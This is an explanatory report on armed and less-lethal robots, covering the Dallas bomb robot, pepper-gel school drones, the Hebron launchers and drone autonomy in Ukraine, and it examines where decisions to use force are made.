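# Armed and less-lethal robots: how machine sensing and decision software could change escalation in policing and war

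## Less-lethal force, armed robots and escalation: the basic terms

Armed robots are machines that carry a weapon and have no person aboard. Some drive on wheels or treads, some walk on four legs, and others fly or float. Together they are usually called uncrewed systems. A person may steer one from a distance or leave part of the work to software. Police have so far used robots mostly to look around and to handle bombs. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes police use of force by robot as rare. Its starkest example is from 2016, when Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot that carried explosives. Newer machines carry pepper spray, electric-shock weapons or very loud sirens, and some have software that searches camera images for threats and proposes or begins a response.

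A high school in Deltona, Florida, is among the first places to try such machines. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, that are stored in armoured boxes in the hallways until a teacher presses an alert button. Pilots in Austin, Texas, then fly them towards the gunman, aiming to reach him in 15 seconds, well before most police could arrive, and to distract him with noise, pepper balls or a collision. *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the drones also use AI gun detection, but a program wrote that summary, and Blad mentions only cameras and human pilots. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

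Suppose detection software is in use and marks a gun in the hand of a student running from the noise. The pilot has a shaky picture and a few seconds to decide, and no officer has reached the corridor. Whether pepper hits the student depends on the pilot, the software, whoever wrote the pilot's instructions, and how far the pilot trusts the box on the screen.

### Less-lethal and non-lethal

Police and soldiers use less-lethal force to stop or deter a person without killing them, though it sometimes kills. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, include among its tools electric-shock weapons (Taser is the best-known brand), pepper spray, tear gas, police dogs, rubber bullets and bean-bag rounds. They warn that all of these carry some risk of injury. The United Nations uses the more cautious term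 "less-lethal" in its *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020). Armed forces mostly keep the older name, "non-lethal weapons", and also use the term "intermediate force capabilities".

The term "non-lethal" describes what the user intends, but it sounds like a promise about what will happen. Rubber and plastic bullets, for example, can kill. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a 2017 review of the medical literature, drew on 26 articles covering 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck accounted for about half of the deaths and more than four fifths of the disabilities, so the same round can bruise or kill depending on where it hits.

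Those figures do not give the risk from a single shot, because they count only people with a recorded injury and leave out rounds that missed or left an unrecorded bruise. They also depend heavily on which studies a reviewer collects. A separate review from the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights found 2,190 injured people, of whom at least 12 died and 941 had permanent disabilities. That is a similar number of injured people, but under a quarter of the deaths and three times as many disabilities. Both reviews support the claim that these rounds kill and maim, but neither supports an estimate of how often they do.

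People disagree about how many deaths Tasers cause. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2017) obtained official cause-of-death rulings for 712 people who died after police stunned them. In 153 of those cases, the ruling listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor, usually alongside heart disease, drugs or other injuries. The manufacturer counted only 24 deaths, 18 from falls after a shock and six from fires started by the weapon's spark, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity. Medical examiners also counted shocks that helped to kill people who were already ill or drugged. Which count is right depends partly on medicine and partly on what "cause" means. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022), an update for clinicians, concludes from British use-of-force reports that the weapon is relatively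 safe if police use it lawfully, but still links it to a small number of deaths.

Less-lethal force often involves no weapon. *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports at least 1,036 deaths in the United States between 2012 and 2021 after police used force that was not supposed to kill, including holds, blows and an officer's body weight. Medical officials named the police as a cause or a contributor in about half of the cases. A comparison between a robot and an officer is therefore incomplete if it covers only the officer's gun.

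The harm these weapons do depends on misuse as well as design. ProPublica cites research that found more than 100,000 tear-gas injuries since 2015, over 5,000 of them serious, including 14 deaths caused by the impact of gas canisters. Physicians for Human Rights' *Charting the Crackdown* lists 412 incidents in which American agencies misused crowd-control weapons at immigration protests between June 2025 and June 2026. "Less-lethal" is a more accurate term for all of these tools than "non-lethal" because it means only that they are less likely to kill than a gun.

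### The ladder of force

Police trainers often rank force by severity on a "use-of-force continuum". The lowest level is an officer's visible presence, followed by spoken commands, hands-on physical force, less-lethal weapons and finally lethal force, which in practice usually means a gun. Nielsen and colleagues put less-lethal weapons between physical and lethal force, level with the baton. The levels are not always evenly spaced, and police forces buy equipment to fill the gaps. Bleetman and colleagues recount that British police adopted the Taser in 2003 because they had little between incapacitant spray and firearms.

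An officer is meant to match force to the suspect's resistance, and so has to keep reassessing the suspect and adjusting the response. The officer does not have to go through the levels of force in order. An officer who faces a raised gun may start at the highest level, and one whose suspect gives up should reduce the force.

A single drone can carry equipment for several levels of force. According to the Dallas Observer, the school drones have a siren, speakers through which police can talk, and pepper, and in the worst case a pilot can fly one into the gunman at 60 miles an hour. The siren and speakers provide presence and command, and the pepper is ordinary less-lethal force. The collision is harder to classify, because the maker says its purpose is to distract, but a hard object at that speed could plainly do serious damage to a face or throat. A drone with this equipment cannot grip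 an arm, stand in a doorway or walk somebody outside, as an officer can, so its pilot has no option between talking and pepper.

The military counterpart is a set of orders called rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when, where and against whom they may use force. A common sequence runs from warning to disabling to killing. If a small boat approaches a warship fast, for example, the crew hails it by radio, then uses lights or a siren, then fires warning shots into the water. If the boat keeps coming, the crew may shoot at its engine, and only after that at the people in it. Intermediate force capabilities fall in the middle of this sequence, as pepper spray and Tasers do in policing.

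Unlike police, soldiers in an armed conflict may lawfully attack enemy fighters without trying lesser force first, because the target's status as an enemy fighter is normally enough. Graduated steps matter most for soldiers when they do not know who they are facing, as at a checkpoint, outside a base or at sea in peacetime. Police must presume that the person in front of them keeps the right to life, and they may use lethal force only if that particular person poses a grave threat.

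### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the severity or scope of force. In a single encounter, it usually means moving from a shouted order to pepper spray, or from pepper spray to a gun, but it can also mean that more people get hurt or join in. Between states, severity rises when one side goes from jamming a drone to sinking a crewed ship, and scope widens when the fighting reaches new territory, new kinds of target or a third country. States rarely agree in advance on which steps count as escalation. One government may shoot down a drone as a serious blow while its rival treats it as a loss of equipment, or the reverse.

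Deliberate escalation is a choice to use a higher level of force. Justin Marston, whose company makes the school drones, told the Dallas Observer that if a gunman still means to murder children after the siren and the pepper, "we can escalate further". The pilot in that case would choose the next step because it is more severe.

Inadvertent escalation happens when someone acts deliberately but does not foresee that the act will escalate the conflict. In the autumn of 1950, for example, United Nations forces under American command crossed into North Korea and pushed towards the Chinese border to finish the war against North Korea. China saw the advance as a threat to itself and sent in a large army, and the fighting lasted until 1953.

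Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that caused it. In April 2021, a police officer in Brooklyn Center, Minnesota, shouted "Taser" during a traffic stop, then shot and killed Daunte Wright. The officer had meant to use less-lethal force but had drawn a handgun by mistake.

These categories lead to different remedies. Better safety catches and training might prevent a mix-up of weapons, but they would not have helped in Korea, where the equipment worked and one side misjudged the other. Software makes escalation harder to classify. For example, a program might mistake a phone for a gun, causing a drone to fire a pepper irritant at the person holding it, who panics and runs at the police. The classification depends on whether a person approved the shot, even though the program's error is the same. If a pilot approved it, the escalation is inadvertent, because the pilot intended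 the act but misjudged the result. If no one did, "accidental" seems the better word, because no one intended that shot.

### Levels of human involvement

The software's possible jobs are easier to compare on a single machine. One example is a drone in a locked warehouse at night, with a camera, software that recognises guns, and a launcher for pepper balls. An intruder stands in an aisle with something in one hand.

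Under remote control, a pilot watches the video, steers, aims, fires and makes every decision about the intruder. The software may still help a little with steering. Isaacs and colleagues describe "assisted teleoperation", in which a robot avoids a collision by itself when its user steers it at an obstacle.

The drone could instead fly its own patrol. It finds the intruder, draws a box around the object and labels it a gun, but fires pepper only if an operator approves. This arrangement is called "human in the loop" because a person must approve each use of force.

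The American military's nearest term is "semi-autonomous", which covers slightly more because the operator need not approve every shot. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The warehouse operator could mark the intruder once and leave the drone to follow, aim and fire, even if the radio link then failed. If there were three intruders, the operator could mark them as a group, and the drone could fire at each without further approval.

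With a human on the loop, the drone fires unless a supervisor stops it. It reports that it has found an armed intruder and will fire pepper in, say, five seconds. The supervisor can stop it during those five seconds, which are called the veto window. If the supervisor is looking at another screen, the drone fires. With a human in the loop, the same lapse of attention would have left the drone hovering, because it would have needed the supervisor's approval to fire.

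In the last case, someone switches the drone on, sends it into the warehouse and goes home. The drone picks out the intruder and fires without further human action. Under American policy, a weapon that can do this is an autonomous weapon system. The supervised version with the veto window also counts as autonomous, because the drone still selects its own target and the person at the screen can only interrupt it.

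A robot that moves autonomously does not necessarily use force autonomously. It may patrol all night without supervision and still be unable to fire unless a person pulls the trigger. Isaacs and colleagues make the related point that one robot can operate at several levels of autonomy, remotely controlled for one task, supervised for another and unsupervised for a third. Asking a seller whether a robot is autonomous therefore won't establish who controls the launcher, so a buyer needs to ask that directly.

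Real weapons are hard to label for the same reason. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone runs the whole mission. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the human "in the loop". Both descriptions can be true of the same aircraft, because the level of human control depends on settings and orders as well as engineering. An army or police force could therefore change that level without buying a new machine.

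### Who decides, how often, and within what limits

The point of decision is the step at which a person or program decides whether to use force on a given target, and it is the first thing to establish about any of these systems. Formally, the decision may belong to a pilot or a commander. But if the software has already found the target, classified it as a threat and aimed the weapon, that person may exercise real judgement or do little more than click to approve.

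Robots may also change how often force is used. A drone armed with a pepper irritant might spare someone whom an officer would otherwise have shot. But police might also send it into situations where officers would otherwise have talked, waited or stayed away, which would increase the total amount of force even if each use were milder. Uncrewed machines could have a similar effect between states, because a government may be more willing to send them when no crew is at risk, and its opponent may be more willing to shoot them down.

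An autonomy threshold is a limit in law, policy or design beyond which a machine may not proceed without a human decision. A police force could set the threshold at firing, so that a drone may search for and follow people by itself but may not fire without a person's approval. A lower threshold would also require a person to choose whom the drone follows. A higher one would require approval to fire a bullet but not a burst of pepper irritant.

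## Where the decision to use force is made in police and security robots

A rule that a robot may not fire without a person's approval covers one step of a longer process. Before the robot hurts anyone, somebody or something has to notice a person, work out what that person is doing and pick a response, and a different person or program may handle each part. Nine steps cover most systems. Suppose a camera in a school corridor films a boy with a dark object in his hand:

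1. Detect. The camera's software reacts to the object. A teacher who sees the boy and presses an alarm button does the same job.
2. Classify. The software or a person decides whether the object is a pistol, a phone or a cordless drill.
3. Track. The system keeps hold of the same boy as he turns corners and passes other students in the same hooded top.
4. Judge intent. He may be about to shoot, or he may have taken the gun from someone who was.
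5. Choose a response. The options might be to wait, talk, sound a siren, spray pepper or ram him.
6. Authorise. Someone with the authority to do so approves the response, or a rule written earlier approves it in advance.
7. Release. The pepper leaves the nozzle.
8. Assess. Someone checks whether it hit the right boy and whether he still poses a threat.
9. Stop. The force ends because he has surrendered or escaped, or because he turns out to have been holding a drill.

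An officer in the corridor does all of this alone, sometimes in a second or two, and may go back from assessing to judging several times. A robot system divides the work, and an early mistake carries through the later steps. If the software mistakes a drill for a pistol, the tracking, aim and approval can all go as planned and the boy still gets pepper in his eyes. Judging intent is probably the hardest step to automate, because a gunman and a plain-clothes officer hunting him can look the same on camera.

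### Four ways the decision moves

The decision to use force can shift to whoever writes the rules for alerts and responses. Somebody has to choose how sure gun-detection software must be before it raises an alarm, which alarms justify launching a drone, and what the drone does when it arrives. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), Justin Marston, whose company makes the Florida school drones, says they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could if one of the students pulled a knife. Such a rule settles part of the response before a fight starts. The person who writes it may never see the fight, and the pilot who applies it may feel that little is left to decide.

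The decision can also move to a remote human operator, who sees only the camera's view, slightly delayed, and can't glance behind or ask a bystander what happened. But nobody at the scene can shoot the operator, who therefore has less reason than an officer there to fire out of fear. Which of these matters more depends on the situation. A patient operator may do better than a frightened officer when watching one man in an empty car park, but worse when watching a corridor full of running teenagers.

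In a system with a veto window, the robot uses force by default unless a supervisor stops it in time. A supervisor who does nothing because they can't tell what the picture shows has in effect chosen force, and inattention leads to the same result.

Finally, the decision to use force can be automated, as in an autonomous weapon system. The engineer who sets the firing threshold then makes part of that decision in advance for everyone the machine will encounter, whereas an officer would make it for one person.

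### How long a veto lasts

A drone flying at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second. If it signals that it will ram a person 100 metres away unless a supervisor stops it, the supervisor has about 3.7 seconds to do so.

The supervisor has less than 3.7 seconds, because the drone cannot stop instantly. If it brakes at 1 g, it needs about 37 metres to stop, so a veto has to reach it within the first 63 metres, or 2.4 seconds. Sending the video to the supervisor and the command back takes perhaps 0.3 seconds in total, and pressing a button takes about half a second more. That leaves roughly 1.5 seconds to look at the picture, understand it and decide. A racing drone can brake harder than this, and a swerve takes less room than a full stop, so a good design might add most of a second. Indoors, where distances are shorter, a drone flying at 50 mph crosses 30 metres of corridor in 1.3 seconds, and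 a supervisor who has just looked up from another screen has no practical veto.

A designer could lengthen the veto window by making the drone hover for ten seconds before it attacks, but that would give a real gunman ten more seconds to shoot. The main argument for these machines is speed, and anyone who buys one for that reason has a reason to keep the window short.

Requiring approval avoids the problem of the silent supervisor, but a police force still has to decide when to require it, for example before the drone launches or only before it uses force. Suppose checking an alarm takes 20 seconds and the flight takes ten. If someone must check the alarm before approving the launch, the drone arrives 30 seconds after the alarm. If only the use of force needs approval, the drone can fly during the check, arriving after ten seconds and using force after 20. The person who approves the force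 also has the drone's video as well as the original alarm.

With the earlier launch, an armed drone enters the corridor after every false alarm and can frighten people, collide with them or draw fire. The person who approves force must also decide while the drone is facing a suspect and colleagues are waiting for an answer, which may make it harder to refuse. Requiring approval before launch prevents most of these problems, but it does little to protect a bystander whom the pilot mistakes for the gunman, because the person who approved the launch had not yet seen the target through the drone's camera.

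A rule requiring approval before release is harder to apply to ramming, because the drone itself is the weapon and nothing separate is released. The rule would have to define release as something like flying within five metres of a person. Otherwise, a pilot could go from following someone to hitting them without ever needing approval. If the rule sets such a distance, approval before release seems the better choice for a force that can require only one approval, because the decision is made when the information is best. A force that worries mainly about false alarms could require both and accept the delay.

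### Dallas, 2016

In Dallas, police used a robot to carry a weapon but made every decision themselves. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot police officers at a downtown rally, killing five, and then held out inside a building. Talks with him failed after about two hours, according to The Washington Times (2016). Officers then sent in a bomb-disposal robot with a pound of C-4 explosive, and the explosion killed him. The police chief, David Brown, said that they improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes, and WTVR (2016) reported that Brown made the final decision.

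Atherton's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* reports, citing the police department, that the machine was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. Its operators steer it by cable or radio, see through its camera and talk through its two-way microphone. The robot had no part in finding Johnson, judging his intentions or choosing the response. The decision moved from the officers trading fire with him to Chief Brown, who was not in the firefight, and the distance gave police more time. This type of robot travels at about walking pace, so Brown and his officers could have called it back for most of its journey.

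Distance did not give the police a milder option. The next morning, Brown said of the bomb, "We saw no other option" (The Texas Tribune, 2016). Nor could they use a little force, see whether Johnson gave up and then stop, as an officer can with spray, because the bomb released all its force at once.

Johnson apparently did not know the robot was armed. According to iNFOnews, members of the SWAT team, the department's tactical unit, later told The Dallas Morning News that they had told him it was bringing a phone. A warning might have led him to surrender or to shoot the robot. The trick also affects later sieges, because police do use these robots to negotiate, and someone who remembers Dallas has a reason to distrust one that arrives with a phone.

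Nobody had written rules for this decision beforehand, so Brown had no policy to follow. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the 12 pages the department released to suggest that it had ever considered arming the machine. Brown told CNN that he would do it again in the same circumstances. The Associated Press' *Officials* reported in 2018 that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, notes that American police have not used a robot for lethal force since.

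### The school drones

With the drones at Deltona High School, the decision to use force is made much further from the scene, and much faster. Mithril Defense, of Austin, Texas, runs them under the name Campus Guardian Angel. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least nine schools due to have them in the 2026-27 school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Georgia's list is a little uncertain, because WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* reported that the state had confirmed its choices in late May, while the Inquirer still described them as unsettled two months later.

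Early in 2026 the company expected the drones to be operating at its three Florida schools by the end of March, but in May, in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026), Marston promised August for Deltona. LaGrone (2026) reported in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that pupils returned in August to schools with drones on campus. In mid-October, Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, still described Deltona as the first school to try the idea. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a pilot using one of the drones on a real attacker.

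A person or a program can raise the alarm. Teachers have an app and panic buttons, but DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, notes that a camera with weapon-detection software can also set off a response. In ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026), Bill King, the company's other founder, explains that the county's schools already run AI gun detection, and that if someone takes a gun out of a truck in the car park, his team gets a location and a picture. So although people fly the drones at Deltona, software can start the process and influence whom the pilots look for.

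The work then passes to a team in Austin, which Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes as having 11 members. Four fly the drones, one tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots towards it, another person chooses the most useful camera views, and others talk to teachers, students and parents. This division of labour is sensible in a crisis, but the pilot who releases the pepper may be relying on a colleague's description of the suspect, and that colleague may be relying on a picture that a program selected.

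The company's account of when the drones take off has changed. In April 2025, Marston told Magill (2025), in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*, that staff would be able to use a school's own cameras to help determine whether a threat was real before they deployed a drone. *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (Texas Tribune, early 2026) describes staff investigating an alert while they activate the drones. Doing both at once saves time and moves the safeguard from launch to release, but it also makes each false alarm more likely to put a drone in a corridor.

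Marston told Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, that pilots normally use the siren first, then pepper gel, then a collision, and move to the next step only if the person does not surrender. He compared the collision to a blow from a baseball bat. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, says in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that pilots would go straight to ramming or pepper gel if someone were already shooting, but would first try to talk to a child who was only walking down a corridor with a gun.

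The decision therefore depends heavily on telling the shooter from someone nearby who is holding something. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. Through a small camera, an officer running towards gunfire with a pistol drawn would look much like the suspect. The team is in contact with the police and could ask where their officers are if there was time.

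Accounts differ on who can authorize the school drones to use force. According to The Washington Times (2025), only a sworn officer of the school district may do so. DroneXL reports that the company's pilots defer to the police in most cases but reserve the right to act independently during an attack. Marston told Magill in April 2025 that lawyers were still working out who would take responsibility, so the policy may have changed over the following year. Still, an officer's approval would be hard to get in time, because the drones are supposed to confront a gunman within 15 seconds of the alarm. Within that time, an officer who may be under fire would have to answer a call, understand the situation and approve force. Georgia also plans to test the drones in some schools that have no officer on site.

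Both accounts could be true if a sworn officer authorised the force in advance, for example by agreeing at the start of the year that pilots may spray anyone who is shooting. A pilot about a thousand miles from Florida would then decide whether a particular teenager was shooting. The pilot would therefore make the decision to use force in each case. DroneXL also concludes that a human pilot makes every decision to use force, and King told Dawn that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones.

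The decision to stop using force gets less attention than the decision to start. Marston told Magill that the team keeps applying what the company calls "effects" until the shooter surrenders or retreats somewhere the drones cannot reach, in which case they guard the area. But the pilot has to recognise surrender, and the drone makes it harder for the person to show it. Someone with pepper gel in their eyes and a siren at head height may stagger or flail, and may not hear an order to lie down.

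Most claims about how well this works come from the company. It aims to respond in five seconds, reach the attacker in 15 and incapacitate or at least weaken them within a minute. The company says it proved this was possible at its first school demonstration, where three special forces soldiers played the attackers, and Marston concluded that waves of cheap drones could overwhelm even them. A test against soldiers is better evidence than a drone hitting a dummy, but the soldiers knew they were in an exercise, and the pilots knew that everyone they met was either an attacker or part of the test.

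The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objects that the demonstrations it has seen online show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also asks what happens if a gunman shoots at a drone while students are running away behind it. Some drones may not reach the gunman at all. Blad reports that they can break some windows but can't get through a closed door until someone opens it, and that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, which makes the attacker harder to locate.

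The programme is also smaller than some descriptions suggest. In November 2025 the Washington Times described a pilot of 500 drones at dozens of schools, but the same article listed only four Texas schools and an embassy school in Washington as hosting tests that year. The Texas Tribune counted 25 demonstrations across the country, and Boerne, the Texas district that had worked most closely with the company, had no contract with it.

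Florida plans to judge its trial by the number of violent incidents, response times, and whether parents, students and staff say they feel safer. Shootings are so rare at any single school that the incident count will probably not show whether the trial worked. It would also help to record every launch, what triggered it, and whether the person the pilot followed was armed. Those records would begin to show how well the early steps work, even if no shooting occurs.

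### The launcher in Hebron

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remotely controlled launcher over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. The system was made by Smart Shooter, an Israeli company best known for computerised rifle sights. The army described it as a trial and said it would use only crowd-control munitions, such as tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds. Two months later the Associated Press reported on similar launchers above al-Aroub, a nearby refugee camp. Witnesses there said the launchers had fired tear gas and sponge rounds at young people throwing stones.

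The machine follows a target in its camera image and keeps the launcher pointed at it. A soldier elsewhere watches the screen, picks the target and fires, and the company has stressed that a person always makes that choice. Headlines about "AI guns" made the system sound more independent than it is. Because the soldier is away from the launcher, thrown stones can't hit them, which removes one reason to fire and also one reason to hold back or leave.

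With Smart Shooter's rifle sights, a person decides to shoot, but software controls exactly when the gun fires. The shooter marks a target on the display and holds down the trigger, and the computer lets the gun fire only when it calculates that the round will hit. If the target drops a stone and raises both hands before then, the shooter has to notice and release the trigger. The delay is usually short, so little control shifts to the software, but a buyer of a launcher that uses the same technology would need to check both whether a human pulls the trigger and whether a human chooses the moment of firing.

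### Tear-gas drones

Police and soldiers have dropped tear gas on people from drones for years. Israeli forces did so over Palestinian protests at the Gaza border fence in 2018, and Israeli police did so at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem in April 2022. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear-gas shells from drones on farmers trying to march to Delhi. Some of the farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors.

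In these cases the drone carries the gas and sends back pictures, a commander decides to disperse the crowd, and a pilot chooses where to release the gas. Manufacturers advertise drones that can carry more canisters or follow a route by themselves, but neither feature lets a drone select a person to gas.

Using gas involves fewer decisions than targeting an individual, because nobody has to track one protester or judge what that protester means to do. The commander makes a single judgement about a crowd, and the gas reaches the stone-thrower, the medic and the person trying to leave. Gas fired from a launcher on the ground is also indiscriminate, but the launcher's range and the position of the police line give people some idea of where it will land. A drone can drop gas behind them, across their way out. The pilot's choice of where to drop it can therefore matter as much as the commander's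 decision to disperse the crowd, and the pilot may make that choice alone, with a poor aerial view of the exits.

### Machines that fire without a human trigger

There is no public record of a police force, a school or an army fielding a robot that picks out a person and fires a less-lethal weapon without a human trigger. The systems in Dallas, Deltona and Hebron and the tear-gas drones all relied or rely on a person to trigger them. Secret programmes may exist, and armies do not publish every setting of every weapon. But a device that sprayed or shocked people in public by itself would leave injured witnesses, so it would be hard to keep secret for long.

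Some simpler products come close. A few burglar alarms release pepper spray or thick fog when a motion sensor trips, with nobody watching. They fill a room rather than aim at anyone, so they work more like a trap than a robot, and they would affect a firefighter or a child home early just as they would a thief. In 2024 a Slovenian company went further and advertised PaintCam Eve, a home-security camera meant to recognise a stranger, give a spoken warning and then fire paintballs or tear-gas pellets. The advertisement does not establish that the camera works or that anyone relies on it, but it shows that a small company thought it could combine detection, classification, warning and release in one household product, using parts already on sale.

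## Software that directs armed drones

While a home camera that fires at strangers combines the sensor, the software and the weapon in one device, armies usually spread them across several machines. For example, one drone films a vehicle, another attacks it, and a program on a computer behind the front connects the two. The program is a decision node if it takes in sensor data and selects targets or assigns actions for the armed machines. Most decision nodes are orchestration software, which joins sensor feeds, assigns tasks and coordinates many drones or robots at once.

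Armies want this software partly because drones need so many people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that hitting one target with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war, so any saving in people per strike adds up quickly.

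### From video to strike

If an army has ten reconnaissance drones over one stretch of front, the software puts their video on a single map, along with satellite images, intercepted radio signals and reports from soldiers. It has to identify a truck filmed by two drones as one truck, or the army may attack it twice. Image recognition then marks likely targets, and the program matches each target to an armed drone that can reach it. Next it puts the strikes in order, for example by sending a drone against an air-defence vehicle before the others arrive. Afterwards it records what each drone hit, so the next unit doesn't waste a drone on a wreck.

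How software matches drones to targets affects who gets hurt. Suppose drone A could reach a howitzer in four minutes and a truck in three, while drone B needs ten minutes for the howitzer and four for the truck. A program that starts with the quickest pairing sends A to the truck, which leaves B to reach the howitzer after ten minutes. A program that minimises the time until the last strike sends A to the howitzer and B to the truck, and both arrive in four minutes.

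If the truck is parked beside a house and B carries the bigger warhead, the faster plan is more dangerous for the people in the house. The program will still choose it unless somebody has programmed it to account for that danger. A commander who approves the plan may see only a list of pairs and times.

### Autonomy aboard the drone

A drone can also carry software that navigates without satellite signals, recognises targets or steers the last part of an attack. The main reason for using such software is jamming. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which often fails close to the target, where the enemy's jammers are.

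The cheapest version only completes an attack that a pilot has started. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300. Its operator locks on to a target, and the drone's camera software then follows that patch of the image without recognising what it shows. The software keeps following the target if the link to the operator drops, but the operator can then no longer call off the attack. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025, so this kind of autonomy is already common.

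The lock can also shift to another object, for instance from a moving car to something it passes. James Andreasen, an American Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the group assisting Ukraine, writes for the Modern War Institute that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand. They hit the target more often that way, and they notice when the software has locked onto the wrong object.

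In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal and use its own camera software to identify and prioritise targets. It is unclear how often the drones needed those abilities.

Russia's V2U attack drone seems to go further. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no external link. Nobody could have approved a later drone's choice of target, redirected the drone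 or stopped it after launch.

The V2U's onboard processor and trained image-recognition network are better evidence that it chooses its own targets than its missing modem, because a drone flying to coordinates loaded before launch doesn't need a modem either. Some of the computing power may be used for navigation, though. In a report from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but V2Us still had modems that summer, so the incident alone doesn't rule out a remote operator.

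CSIS analysts have not settled on a description either. Their study of Russian drones concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but later in the same paper they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The public evidence does not support a claim much stronger than "likely."

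A drone and the software that commands it can each be autonomous even if the other is not. A V2U without a modem can't receive commands in flight. Conversely, sophisticated orchestration software could direct drones that only fly to the coordinates they receive. Jamming is a bigger problem for the second arrangement, because it works only while messages get through.

### Carrier drones and ground robots

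Some drones extend the range of others by carrying them or relaying their signals. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russia has been upgrading "mothership" drones since late 2025 and using mesh networks, in which each drone relays the others' signals. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reports that Russia uses its long-range Gerbera and Shahed drones to deliver small attack drones.

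A carrier becomes a decision node when it starts assigning targets. If it only releases a small drone and relays the video, a pilot far away still picks the target. The Russian company Kronshtadt intended its Grom, a large armed drone presented in 2021, to command up to ten small drones in the air, assigning their targets and changing their tasks in flight. In 2024 the Grom was still in development, and CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had used that kind of swarm control in combat.

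Ground robots are better developed for transport than for directing armed drones. In Ukraine they carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) shows an American version, still being trialed, with a quadcopter on a tether. Soldiers tried it out in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. A tethered drone can lift a camera or an antenna above trees and hills, so such a vehicle could relay signals for armed drones.

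### Delta and its Russian counterparts

Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers and is now the whole military's battlefield management system. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes its use in an underground command post. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line in a live drone video. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on a map that every nearby unit could see, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed, so the officer sent the video and location to two other units to try again.

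Andreasen watched parts of the same process and describes who does what. An image-recognition program called Avengers scans the video and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks it, classifies it only as far as the picture allows (perhaps just "car" or "unknown") and publishes it to the map with the time, the image and the name of whoever reported it. The local commander, who already has authority to attack in that area, decides whether to strike. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) describes Target Hub, a part of Delta that units use to build target lists and assign strikes on the map. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that Mission Control, another part of Delta launched in early 2026, turns the data that units enter into a dashboard within minutes.

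A Ukrainian chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery shells once came at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. Much of the time saved seems to come from removing steps such as radio calls and requests to headquarters. Delta has therefore moved some decisions to local commanders, who can attack without asking a distant superior. With the Florida school drones, decisions moved farther away, to pilots in another state.

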